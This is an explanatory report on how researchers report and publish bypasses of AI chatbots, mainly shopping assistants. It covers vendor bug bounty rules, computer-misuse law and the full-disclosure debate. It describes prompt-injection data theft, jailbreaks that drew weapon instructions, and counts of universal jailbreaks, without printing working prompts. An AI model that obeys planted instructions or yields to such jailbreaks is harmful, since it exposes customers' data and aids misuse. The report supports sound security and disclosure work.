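LayerX's finding came out during a busy period for the company. In May 2026 LayerX announced that Amazon's cloud business would sell its product to customers, and the internet company Akamai has since bought LayerX. Eyal Arazi, who works in product marketing at LayerX, explained the research in Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*, although a security researcher, Roy Paz, had built the demonstration.

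Check Point published at least three findings about ChatGPT in 2026. The first, published on 30 March in Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), was another way for an attacker to collect a user's messages and files without the user noticing. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* used the finding to argue that AI "requires an independent security layer on top". That may be good advice, but Check Point sells that kind of security.

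Cybernews is a news site, but its report also repeatedly quotes a commercial source, Žilvinas Girėnas of nexos.ai, on the dangers of weak controls. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* identifies nexos.ai as a startup that sells businesses a platform for managing AI.

These findings deserve to be taken seriously despite their publishers' commercial interests. A security company that invented a flaw in ChatGPT would take a large risk, because OpenAI could say the flaw wasn't real. Few people outside these companies have both the skills and a reason to spend weeks testing someone else's chatbot. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which findings a company publishes and how much it exaggerates them. The demonstrations by LayerX and Cybernews are more reliable than the conclusions they drew. LayerX showed six assistants copying one harmless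 file, but wrote that an attacker could get an AI browser to "execute any instruction they want". Cybernews obtained session cookies, but advised companies to assume that all chatbots are dangerous.

### Signs of a reliable report

A dated private report makes an account more credible because the vendor has a copy and can contradict a false date. LayerX's account is fairly strong by this standard because it gives a separate date for each of six named companies. Rein also gives exact dates, but they are weaker evidence because readers don't know which company could contradict them.

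A reply from the vendor is better still, especially a direct one. Lenovo replied directly and admitted the flaw, which no company would do lightly. OpenAI's answers about the two later ChatGPT findings mostly reached the public through Check Point. Replies also need some care. Lenovo said its customers were never at risk, but no outsider can check whether that was true in the weeks before the repair.

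A report is most convincing when someone unconnected with the finder has reproduced the attack. In November 2024 the researcher David Kuszmar found a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to discuss subjects such as malware and weapons. He couldn't reach OpenAI, so he reported it through CERT/CC. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* reports that when the finding became public early in 2025, CERT/CC published a note on the flaw, OpenAI thanked the finder in a statement, and journalists at BleepingComputer reproduced the jailbreak. Readers didn't have to take Kuszmar's word for anything important, which made this the easiest of these findings to verify. But the journalists could reproduce the jailbreak only because OpenAI hadn't yet stopped it, so attackers could still use it too.

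Similar findings by Radware, another security company, give Check Point's report weaker support. Radware reported in June 2025 that an attacker could use ChatGPT to steal data from a user's Gmail. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and publicly acknowledged it on 3 September, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, a Radware researcher then found a way around the fix and reported it in September, OpenAI fixed that in mid-December, and Radware published on 8 January 2026. Radware's work makes a theft of Gmail data through ChatGPT much easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm the particular flaw that Check Point found a year later.

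Press coverage is easy to mistake for independent replication. SecurityWeek and Underhill both covered BioShocking, but neither reports trying it. Headlines can also present a fixed flaw as current. CNews ran a headline saying that ChatGPT can be used to read other people's Gmail, but the article explains that the attack no longer works.

Even a public register of AI incidents can be misleading. The OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) includes an AI-written explanation that classes LayerX's demonstration as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the harm was "direct and realized in the proof-of-concept". But the assistants had taken only LayerX's own test file.

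## What vendors' rules and the law allow a researcher to report and publish

Researchers usually report a bypass under the vendor's own rules, which list the flaws the vendor wants reported, what it pays for them and whether the finder may publish. The law adds further limits and a little protection. Both the rules and the law are often unclear about jailbreaks, and the finder may have to choose between keeping quiet and disclosing the bypass without protection.

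### What AI companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for policies on reporting flaws at 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bug bounty platforms, search engines and a standard file that websites use for security contacts. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address.

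Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
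| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that endanger someone's data or account, regardless of the technique used. A researcher can therefore expect most companies with a policy to consider a report that a shopping assistant reveals other customers' orders, but often can't expect the same for a report that it discusses weapons. Companies were also less willing to accept reports of off-task use or leaked system prompts, and in 2023 four companies wrote exclusions for such issues.

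Among companies that explained why they excluded an AI flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrable harm, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 policies, and companies revise their policies often. At least 20 changed their AI terms in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

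Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three groups by their attitude to AI flaws. They called 46 "proactive" for saying which AI reports they want or where to send them. A proactive company can still reject most Rufus-style findings, as the group includes Google and Meta, which both reject jailbreaks. The 115 "silent" companies have a policy or contact address but no terms specific to AI. They may still act on a report. The code editor Cursor had no such terms but repaired flaws that involved prompt injection. The other 103 companies are "restrictive", although only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports and the rest have no reporting channel.

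The study left out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, as most retailers probably do. A large shop may well have an ordinary bug bounty, so the 36% could be too high or too low for retail. But a preliminary look by Piao and colleagues suggested that smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI had not yet written AI-specific rules.

### Amazon's rules

Amazon runs several programmes, and it isn't obvious which covers its shopping assistant. Tenable sent its report on Rufus to the Vulnerability Research Program, which covers the shop. An entry titled *Amazon* in a public directory of bug bounties lists the main US shopping site as in scope and its "Contact Us" functions as out of scope. An older copy of Amazon's rules for this programme contains nothing about AI. AWS, the company's cloud business, takes reports separately.

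Amazon's most detailed terms on AI come from another programme, for its devices and Alexa. Under the version of 25 November 2025, Amazon won't reward reports about what a model writes unless they show a direct effect on the application's security. It would reject, for example, reports of inappropriate text, inappropriate suggestions or malicious code. These rules don't mention Rufus, and they predate Alexa for Shopping, which replaced it. Alexa for Shopping is named after a product covered by this programme, but it appears on a website covered by the other.

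If Amazon applies the same terms to its shop, a jailbreak of the shopping assistant is out of scope unless it does more than produce forbidden text. Most of the published Rufus findings would then earn no reward, including the weapon instructions that Lasso obtained. Amazon could still fix such flaws, and 0Din says Amazon fixed the one 0Din reported.

Amazon's devices programme accepts reports of prompt injection, which it rates from medium to critical, along with access to other customers' data and unauthorized actions on a customer's behalf. It also lists "response manipulation providing guidance to customers", which might cover the brand bias Tenable warned about. The policy is confusing in places, because it rates a model's vulnerability to "solicitation and social engineering" as medium to high but also lists "solicitation" as an excluded issue.

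Researchers can be paid for some AI findings. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* reports that Amazon's public programme had paid more than $55,000 for 30 confirmed AI flaws, an average of just over $1,800 each. It also reports a further programme for Nova, one of the model families behind Rufus. That programme covers jailbreaks, but only researchers Amazon invites may take part. Others can try 0Din, which has listed Rufus among the models it covers and pays $500 to $1,000 for a typical jailbreak.

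Amazon's devices programme has much stricter rules on publication than Project Zero or CERT/CC. Participants agree "not to share publicly or privately any details or descriptions of your findings", and need Amazon's written consent to publish. The policy sets no date after which they may publish without consent, and it makes no exception for reports that Amazon rejects. A researcher who submits a jailbreak could therefore receive no money, see no fix and still have agreed to keep quiet.

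Under the older rules for the shop, researchers also promise not to disclose their findings without Amazon's agreement. If those rules still applied in August 2024, Tenable needed that agreement to publish its Rufus findings, and it doesn't say in its post whether Amazon gave it. Such a rule mainly restrains people who report privately first. It wouldn't have bound Lasso, Tom's Hardware or the users who posted on X, who apparently never entered the programme.

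### Other shops and travel sites

Audible, Amazon's audiobook business, has its own bug bounty. Its rules of August 2025 contain no terms on AI, but they bar researchers from testing support chats, "even ones appearing to be automated". The older rules for Amazon's shop extend a ban on social engineering to anything that looks like an automated chat system. Amazon probably wrote these rules to protect its support staff. But read literally, they could forbid much chatbot research, because talking a chatbot out of its instructions looks a lot like social engineering.

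Policies vary widely at other companies that help people shop or book travel, as Piao and colleagues' examples show. The travel agency Priceline reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". The flight comparison site Skyscanner publishes an example query to help researchers test its AI for bias, but warns that it considers some odd results acceptable for a language model. Piao and colleagues found both companies to be among the nine most supportive of AI research.

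Skroutz, a Greek shopping site, takes the opposite approach and excludes its "AI-chatbot agent" by name. Tripadvisor also declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible. It first excluded an AI product from its bounty in December 2018, well before chatbots like Rufus existed, and that exclusion is the earliest AI term in any of the policies studied. Excluding a product makes clear that researchers aren't invited to test it, but doesn't make it safer. Someone who sees an excluded chatbot leaking customers' data may have no obvious place to report it.

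### Model developers' rules

Google has explained more fully than most vendors why it excludes jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on other users hard to assess. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* tie payment for AI flaws to the likely harm and the probability of an attack. This reasoning fits off-task use well, but less well when the output could help the user hurt someone else.

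Google tells people who find jailbreaks to use the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button with no acknowledgement and a legal form with no promise of action. Neither had a suitable place to describe a method that worked across many requests. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI has a separate safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both authors work in AI safety and are campaigning for better channels, but their account is specific enough for the companies to dispute.

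OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of planted text that reliably hijacks another person's agent or steals their data, the kind of flaw that LayerX and Check Point reported. The program excludes jailbreaks, especially those that only produce rude language, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI may still consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear remedy.

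OpenAI runs separate, temporary contests for jailbreaks that concern biological weapons. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open to applications from 23 April to 22 June, offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get the model to answer all five test questions. An earlier contest, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), used ten questions about biology and chemistry. Participants have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

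Anthropic has three programmes with different rules on publication. For ordinary software flaws, it says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to agree the timing first. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays on a sliding scale for jailbreaks that defeat a particular set of filters. Researchers must apply to join, and they may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after it has been fixed.

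The third programme is much more open. Anthropic began taking reports of jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking when it restored access to its Fable 5 model in 2026. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, because the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak within days of the model's launch. The programme covers only that model, so it wouldn't help someone who bypassed a shopping assistant built on Claude Sonnet.

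| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope? | Payment for a jailbreak | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, devices and Alexa | Only with a direct effect on security | Depends on severity | With Amazon's written consent |
| Amazon, Nova | Yes, for invited researchers | Yes, amount unclear | Terms unclear |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No | None | Terms for jailbreaks unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology contest | Yes, for accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 | Under a confidentiality agreement |
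| Anthropic, model safety | Yes, for accepted applicants | Sliding scale | With Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, hacking help from Fable 5 | Yes, for anyone | None | After agreeing the date |

### When one finding concerns two vendors

Because Rufus drew on several models, someone who got dangerous instructions from it couldn't easily tell whether the weakness lay in a model's training, Amazon's filters or both. If Claude had written the answer, Anthropic would probably want to know, because the same technique might work in other products that use Claude.

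Anthropic's and Amazon's instructions for such cases conflict. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks finders to report a flaw separately to every AI organization it affects. Amazon's devices programme requires finders to report to Amazon first and forbids them to tell any third party without its consent. A researcher who followed Amazon's rules would have to ask its permission before warning Anthropic. Agreements with model developers can create the same conflict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant in a confidential bounty may report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

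Amazon could forward the report, as it did when its own team bypassed Fable 5, but it doesn't promise in its published rules to do so for outside researchers. The problem is worse with smaller shops. A retailer that uses Yuma's chatbot has one supplier for the software and perhaps another for the language model, so a customer who finds a flaw may have three companies to report it to and know the name of only one.

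Piao and colleagues suggest that an operator should either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model developer, or name the AI services it uses and direct researchers to those services' policies. Researchers may get a better answer from the developer, since 48% of the companies in the study that supply models mentioned AI flaws in their rules, compared with 17% of the others. For now, researchers can report a flaw that involves more than one company to CERT/CC, as Kuszmar did with his ChatGPT jailbreak, and several groups want a similar body for AI.

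### Terms of use and computer-misuse law

Breaking a service's terms of use is the most likely legal problem for someone who jailbreaks an assistant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful output violates model developers' usage policies, whatever the person's motive. The company can close the account or, in principle, sue. This is the only legal risk that clearly applies to bypassing a model, and it can apply even to a customer who was only curious.

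Criminal law is less clear. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Amazon offers Rufus to the public, so it isn't obvious that a customer who gets a forbidden answer from it breaks this law. Reading other customers' orders, or entering a support system with an employee's stolen session cookie, is much closer to what the law was designed to punish.

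In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing done solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make products or their users safer. The department also told them not to bring cases based only on a breach of a website's terms. The policy would probably protect a careful researcher who showed that planted text could be used to steal a customer's data. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak that only produces bad text counts as a "security flaw", and prosecutors could argue that it doesn't because some vendors exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

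US copyright law adds a smaller risk, because it restricts breaking technical locks on protected works, including software. Researchers rely on temporary exemptions for good-faith security work. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, reported that four of these were up for renewal, with public comments due by 28 September. The exemptions clearly help someone who takes apart a device or an app, but they may be irrelevant to most jailbreaks, because a chatbot's instructions probably don't count as a technical lock.

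### What a safe harbour covers

A vendor's safe harbour can remove much of this risk, at least from that vendor. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. Amazon's is fairly generous. Amazon promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, treats their research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives the parts of its terms of use that would forbid the work.

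Amazon protects research "under this policy", but the policy excludes most jailbreaks, which leaves a gap for researchers testing shopping assistants. Audible's rules also tell researchers not to test for ineligible flaws, so even looking for an excluded jailbreak might break them. Both companies promise not to act over accidental or good-faith violations. That should reassure an honest tester who misjudged the scope, but less so one who read the exclusion and tested anyway.

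The other gap concerns suppliers. Amazon says it can't authorize activity on other companies' technology, even inside its own products, or guarantee that those companies won't sue. When Claude answered a question in Rufus, Amazon's promise therefore might not have covered the model under attack. Anthropic's disclosure policy applies to systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, and Rufus isn't one of them. A researcher could have followed both companies' rules and still not known whether either promise applied. Anthropic seems unlikely to sue someone who reported a flaw to it, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against the test.

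A researcher who publishes can also lose the protection that made the test safe. Amazon's safe harbour covers only researchers who comply with its policy, which forbids publishing without consent. Someone who waits 90 days, hears nothing and then publishes would be following a widely accepted norm of security research but breaking Amazon's rules.

### British reform and European reporting duties

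Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for good-faith researchers. Campaigners hoped to add one through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which reached its detailed examination in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026. An amendment to the bill concerns a review of such a defence, but *Policy Pulse* could not yet report whether the Lords had accepted it. A review wouldn't protect anyone until Parliament acted on the result, and a future defence might not cover jailbreaks unless its definition of security research included them.

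Some laws also cover the tools used in an attack, which matters more for publishing than for testing. Australia makes it a crime to possess or supply data with intent to commit a computer offence, and *Policy Pulse* compares this to parts of the British Act. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men under these provisions over malicious code allegedly planted in open-source software. That case is very different from a blog post about a chatbot, and the requirement of criminal intent should protect most researchers. But the Australian law has no research defence, so a researcher who wrote a working attack would have to rely on a court's view of their intent.

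The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers rather than researchers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The Act covers software products and the remote computing they depend on, so it could cover an assistant inside a shopping app, but it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that exists only on a retailer's website.

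Even for an app, it's unclear whether the Act covers a model bypass. An injection that steals customers' data looks like an ordinary flaw, but a trick that gets free essays from an assistant might not count as one, however many people use it. If the authorities did treat such tricks as exploited flaws, a popular post on X could trigger the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline. The manufacturer would report to the authorities, not the public, and its duty to report doesn't give the person who wrote the post permission to publish or protection from a lawsuit.

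## The case for publishing working attacks

Some people publish working attacks despite the legal risk because they believe secrecy leaves the public less safe. In November 2001, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who was then chief technology officer of a security company, set out the classic version of this view in *Crypto-Gram*. He was responding to Scott Culp of Microsoft, who had called the publication of software flaws "information anarchy" and asked researchers to keep the details to themselves. Schneier (2001) wrote that the danger from a flaw rises as more people learn of it, jumps when someone writes a tool that exploits it, and falls after a repair. He called the area under this curve of danger over time the "window of exposure".

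Publishing an attack increases the danger on any given day, but it may also lead the vendor to fix the flaw sooner. If publishing doubles the daily danger, total exposure halves when the repair takes a quarter of the time, but doubles when the repair comes no sooner. Schneier thought the previous eight years had settled the matter in favour of publishing, since companies that used to belittle flaws now hurried to fix them.

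Some security teams make a similar case for releasing attack tools. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* comes from researchers at Endgame, which Elastic later bought, who had released software that alters malicious programs so that antivirus models miss them. They argued that defenders can't reduce weaknesses they haven't seen, and they published the best defence they knew of alongside each attack. They also favoured warning affected companies early and giving them generous time to respond.

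People who jailbreak chatbots in public are often less patient. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the best known of them, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, posted a jailbreak on X that anyone could copy into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes Pliny's group of 28 hackers as devoted to "radical transparency". Pliny thinks that content filters are futile and that jailbreaks show people what AI can really do, according to Global Village Space's *Inside the world of LLM jailbreaking*. Schneier wanted vendors to repair their products, whereas Pliny objects to the guardrails themselves. Someone who shares Pliny's view will count a working jailbreak as a benefit even if no vendor responds to it.

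### Announcing a flaw and printing an attack

Someone who finds a flaw can announce it and describe its effects, explain the general technique for exploiting it, or publish an attack that works when copied. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that officials judge a jailbreak's risk partly by how many people could use it, and ranks an openly published prompt as riskier than an openly published technique.

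In a 2001 essay, Schneier supported publishing detailed papers and even demonstration code, but thought it "irresponsible, and possibly criminal" to distribute exploits that anyone could use, because a finished tool lets people with no skill carry out an attack that only an expert could have devised. Demonstration code at the time usually needed more work before a beginner could use it, whereas the text of a chatbot jailbreak can often be used as is. The essay therefore gives less support to printing jailbreaks than its reputation suggests, although Schneier added that in doubtful cases he would rather defenders had the information, even if criminals got it too.

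### Pressure on slow vendors

Schneier's later essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* argues that publishing a flaw pressures the vendor to repair it. Schneier reasons that a flaw mostly harms the vendor's customers, so the vendor has little reason to pay for a repair unless the flaw brings bad publicity. He says researchers tried milder methods first, but vendors ignored private reports, dismissed flaws announced without details as "theoretical", and made repairs only when researchers published complete details.

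Expecting publication may be enough to make a vendor act. In 2006 Schneier wrote that only full disclosure forced vendors to act, and a reply in Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) objected that it was the threat of disclosure that forced them. Schneier largely accepts this in a later essay. He calls the threat almost as good as publication, but warns that it works only as long as researchers really might publish. On this reasoning, researchers need to be free to publish attacks, and some may occasionally have to, but most never will. This also counts against the publication rules of Amazon's devices programme, since a researcher who accepts them gives up the threat.

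The first premise doesn't hold for every kind of bypass. Off-task use costs operators money, so they already have a reason to stop it. They have much less reason to hurry when a planted review misleads a shopper or a chatbot reveals someone's address. But publishing working attacks on these flaws could do customers the most harm.

Public pressure doesn't always lead to a fix. After news of the Chevrolet chatbot's one-dollar sale spread, other people copied the trick and the dealership switched the chatbot off, according to Bugcrowd's *AI deep dive LLM jailbreaking*. An advocate of publishing could fairly call that a success, since an operator that can't make a chatbot safe should probably remove it. But a news story that showed the absurd result without any instructions might have embarrassed the dealership just as much.

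### Claims that others can check

If nobody can repeat an attack, the public has to choose between the finder's word and the vendor's. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in an Intel system for protecting digital video but didn't publish it because he feared prosecution. Intel called the flaw theoretical and maintained that its system was secure. Schneier pointed out that a prospective buyer had no way to tell who was right.

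Showing the result doesn't solve this. At a 2006 security conference, two researchers played a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop in under a minute. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) recommended an essay that used that term for revealing a flaw without really revealing it. Screenshots like those in the McDonald's posts are even weaker evidence than a video.

The US government's June 2026 order restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 relied on an unpublished jailbreak report that almost nobody has read. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested. Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty, believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls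 Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that it described ordinary defensive work and never justified the order. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* argued that the secrecy prevented scrutiny.

Publication would have let many more experts judge the report. But Moussouris could judge it because Anthropic had sent her a copy, so private review can achieve some of what publication would. However, Anthropic chose her as the reader and stood to gain if she found the report unconvincing. The judgment of a reader chosen by neither side, such as CERT/CC, would be more persuasive.

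Checking a fix is harder without the exact attack. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks of Claude, which the company marked "resolved". He says he later tried one again with the same prompts and it still worked. The article includes only his account, with no reply from Anthropic. If he is right, he could find this out only because he had kept the prompts. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had already described a jailbreak of the same name, but only in general terms. Someone who tried and failed to reproduce it from that description wouldn't know whether the vendor had fixed the flaw or their own wording was wrong.

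Some research can't be done without publishing the text of the attack. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares the language of a jailbreak with the language of coercive control, the pattern of manipulation found in abusive relationships. Its ethics statement explains that the argument was impossible to make without reproducing the jailbreak. Most claims about shopping assistants are simpler, since the finder only has to show that the assistant did something it shouldn't.

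### Material for defenders

Attackers can spend as long as they like rebuilding an attack from a vague description, while defenders have other work to do. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers release working code when appropriate. Developers can also train a model on the text of known jailbreaks to make it more resistant, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out when describing JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks and tests.

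Outsiders can use published techniques to compare developers' defences. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, collected more than 60 of these techniques, wrote software to combine them and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The group counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Without public techniques, outsiders would have found it much harder to show that some developers had neglected defences their rivals already used.

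These results support publishing attack techniques more clearly than publishing finished prompts, because FAR.AI assembled the attacks itself. A small shop that bought its chatbot from a supplier couldn't do that. It might benefit more than anyone from a ready-made test, but only if it learned of the test before an attacker did. The supplier is better placed to run the test and could receive the attack privately.

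The two works that recommend sharing attacks also recommend telling vendors first. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* suggests telling them 60 to 90 days before publication where possible, and JailbreakBench's developers shared their material with leading AI companies before releasing it. Their argument for eventually publishing working attacks does not extend to posting one on X the day it works.

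### What attackers already know

Advocates also argue that publishing an attack gives criminals little they couldn't get anyway. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, says in The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* that determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". The same article reports that some people hoard jailbreaks so that AI companies won't fix them. Keeping a flaw secret may therefore hide it only from defenders. Criminals also write their own guides. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes one whose author went on to sell a hacking tool.

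This argument shows at most that printing an attack does little harm. A positive reason to print one has to come from one of the other arguments. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in several commercial models, starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. It says there was no need to notify the vendors because the general techniques were already public, but it withholds the exact prompts because they might help attackers without helping research much. It offers them to researchers on request.

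The word "determined" also matters, because most people who might misuse a shopping assistant aren't determined, and an attack they can copy removes the effort that would have put them off. The premise is least plausible for well-defended systems. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on each of the two models that resisted it and found no universal jailbreak for either, so anyone who published one would be giving attackers something they couldn't easily have found themselves. The premise is much more plausible for off-task use of Rufus, which an ordinary customer can discover by accident.

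### What customers are entitled to know

Schneier argues that people can't assess their own risk if vendors and researchers hide flaws from them. He wants that information when he buys software or votes. The argument seems strong for shopping assistants, since customers may rely on the assistants' advice when they spend money.

But a customer deciding whether to trust an assistant needs to know which product is affected, what could happen to her, whether the vendor has fixed it and what she can do in the meantime. She doesn't usually need to know how the attack works. Rein's report on the unnamed retailer and Tenable's advisory on Yuma both outline the attack, but most shoppers couldn't even tell from them which product is affected.

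An advocate can reply that if a warning leaves out the method, customers have to trust the finder. That is true, but few customers would try the attack themselves. Most would rely on a journalist or expert who had tried it, and the finder can give that person the details privately.

The method matters more to customers when it is just an ordinary question, because anyone can ask it. Suppose the question leads an assistant to give false information about its operator, or to keep recommending one brand for no good reason. Printing the question is then like printing the procedure of a consumer test, and withholding it would make the complaint much less convincing.

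### Flaws that nobody can repair

The argument from pressure holds only if the vendor can fix the flaw. Anthropic suspects, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle. Moussouris thought the behaviour behind the Fable 5 order couldn't be removed without making the model worse at defending software. If publishing can't bring a repair closer, then in Schneier's own terms it widens the window of exposure.

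Advocates reply that an embargo lasting until the flaw is repaired would never end, so the public would go on relying on a product whose weakness only insiders and attackers knew about. Even without a repair, customers can disconnect their accounts and operators can stop giving an assistant private data or the power to buy. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, also warns against exceptions, because every organization with a flaw thinks its case deserves one.

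Yet in 2001 Schneier himself had opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if the flaws couldn't easily be fixed and could cause serious harm. The Endgame researchers thought that publications about dangerous AI models should include ways to reduce the harm, and that not every amateur should have access to the models. So even committed advocates of publishing would probably announce a dangerous, unrepairable flaw but withhold the working attack.

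Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities. It counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it could cause concrete harm soon and has a specific, feasible fix. It classes most weaknesses in model behaviour and safeguards separately, and keeps its freedom to publish partly to give developers a reason to improve. This distinction makes sense for a chatbot that writes essays, but works less well for a dangerous jailbreak with no known fix. Without a fix, waiting is pointless, but a published attack also stays useful for longer.

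### The case applied to shopping assistants

Publishing a working bypass is easiest to defend when it only gets an assistant to do harmless off-task work. No other customer loses data, the operator can limit its own costs, and many vendors don't want the report anyway. The public gains little beyond a better idea of what the assistant can do, but publishing the details can help others correct exaggeration. Punto Informatico could question the Tom's Hardware headline about Rufus only because Tom's Hardware had described what it asked.

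Publication is more useful when an operator makes a misleading claim. If a shop advertised impartial recommendations and a researcher could show that its assistant favoured one brand, the operator would have a strong motive to deny it. Publishing the researcher's questions would let rivals, journalists and regulators check the finding. If the bias came from text that a dishonest seller had planted, the researcher could still publish the questions and answers but withhold the planted text, which another seller might copy.

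The case for publishing is weakest for flaws that expose customers' data. Publishing a working attack on a chatbot that reveals other people's orders lets any reader look up a stranger's address, and the stranger can do nothing about an order already placed. Vendors usually accept reports of such flaws, so the finder can go to them first. If the vendor ignores the report, the finder can name the product, describe the danger and advise shops to switch the chatbot off. If the vendor then calls the flaw theoretical, as vendors did in Schneier's day, the finder can demonstrate it to CERT/CC, using test accounts rather than real customers' orders.

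## The case for keeping bypasses private

Some vendors want people who find a bypass to report it privately and then never discuss it in public, or do so only with the vendor's consent. The argument for this goes back to *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), the essay that Schneier answered that year. Culp wrote it as manager of Microsoft's security response centre, after a year in which computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage. By "information anarchy" he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw, with no regard for how people might use them.

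### Culp's essay

Culp named five recent worms and pointed out that each exploited flaws for which someone had already published such instructions. Some of the worms used the same file names and code as the instructions, so their authors had almost certainly copied from them. He admitted that clever criminals would still write worms without the instructions, but thought that publishing them let relative novices write worms too.

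Culp then answered three arguments for publishing. Supporters said publication helped administrators protect their networks. Culp replied that administrators need the remedy and can apply it without knowing how the attack works, as people do when they take an aspirin for a headache. Supporters also said publication spurred users to protect themselves. Culp answered that vendors had offered patches as much as a year before the worms struck, and few people had installed them. The third argument was that publication put pressure on vendors. Culp warned that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect their customers.

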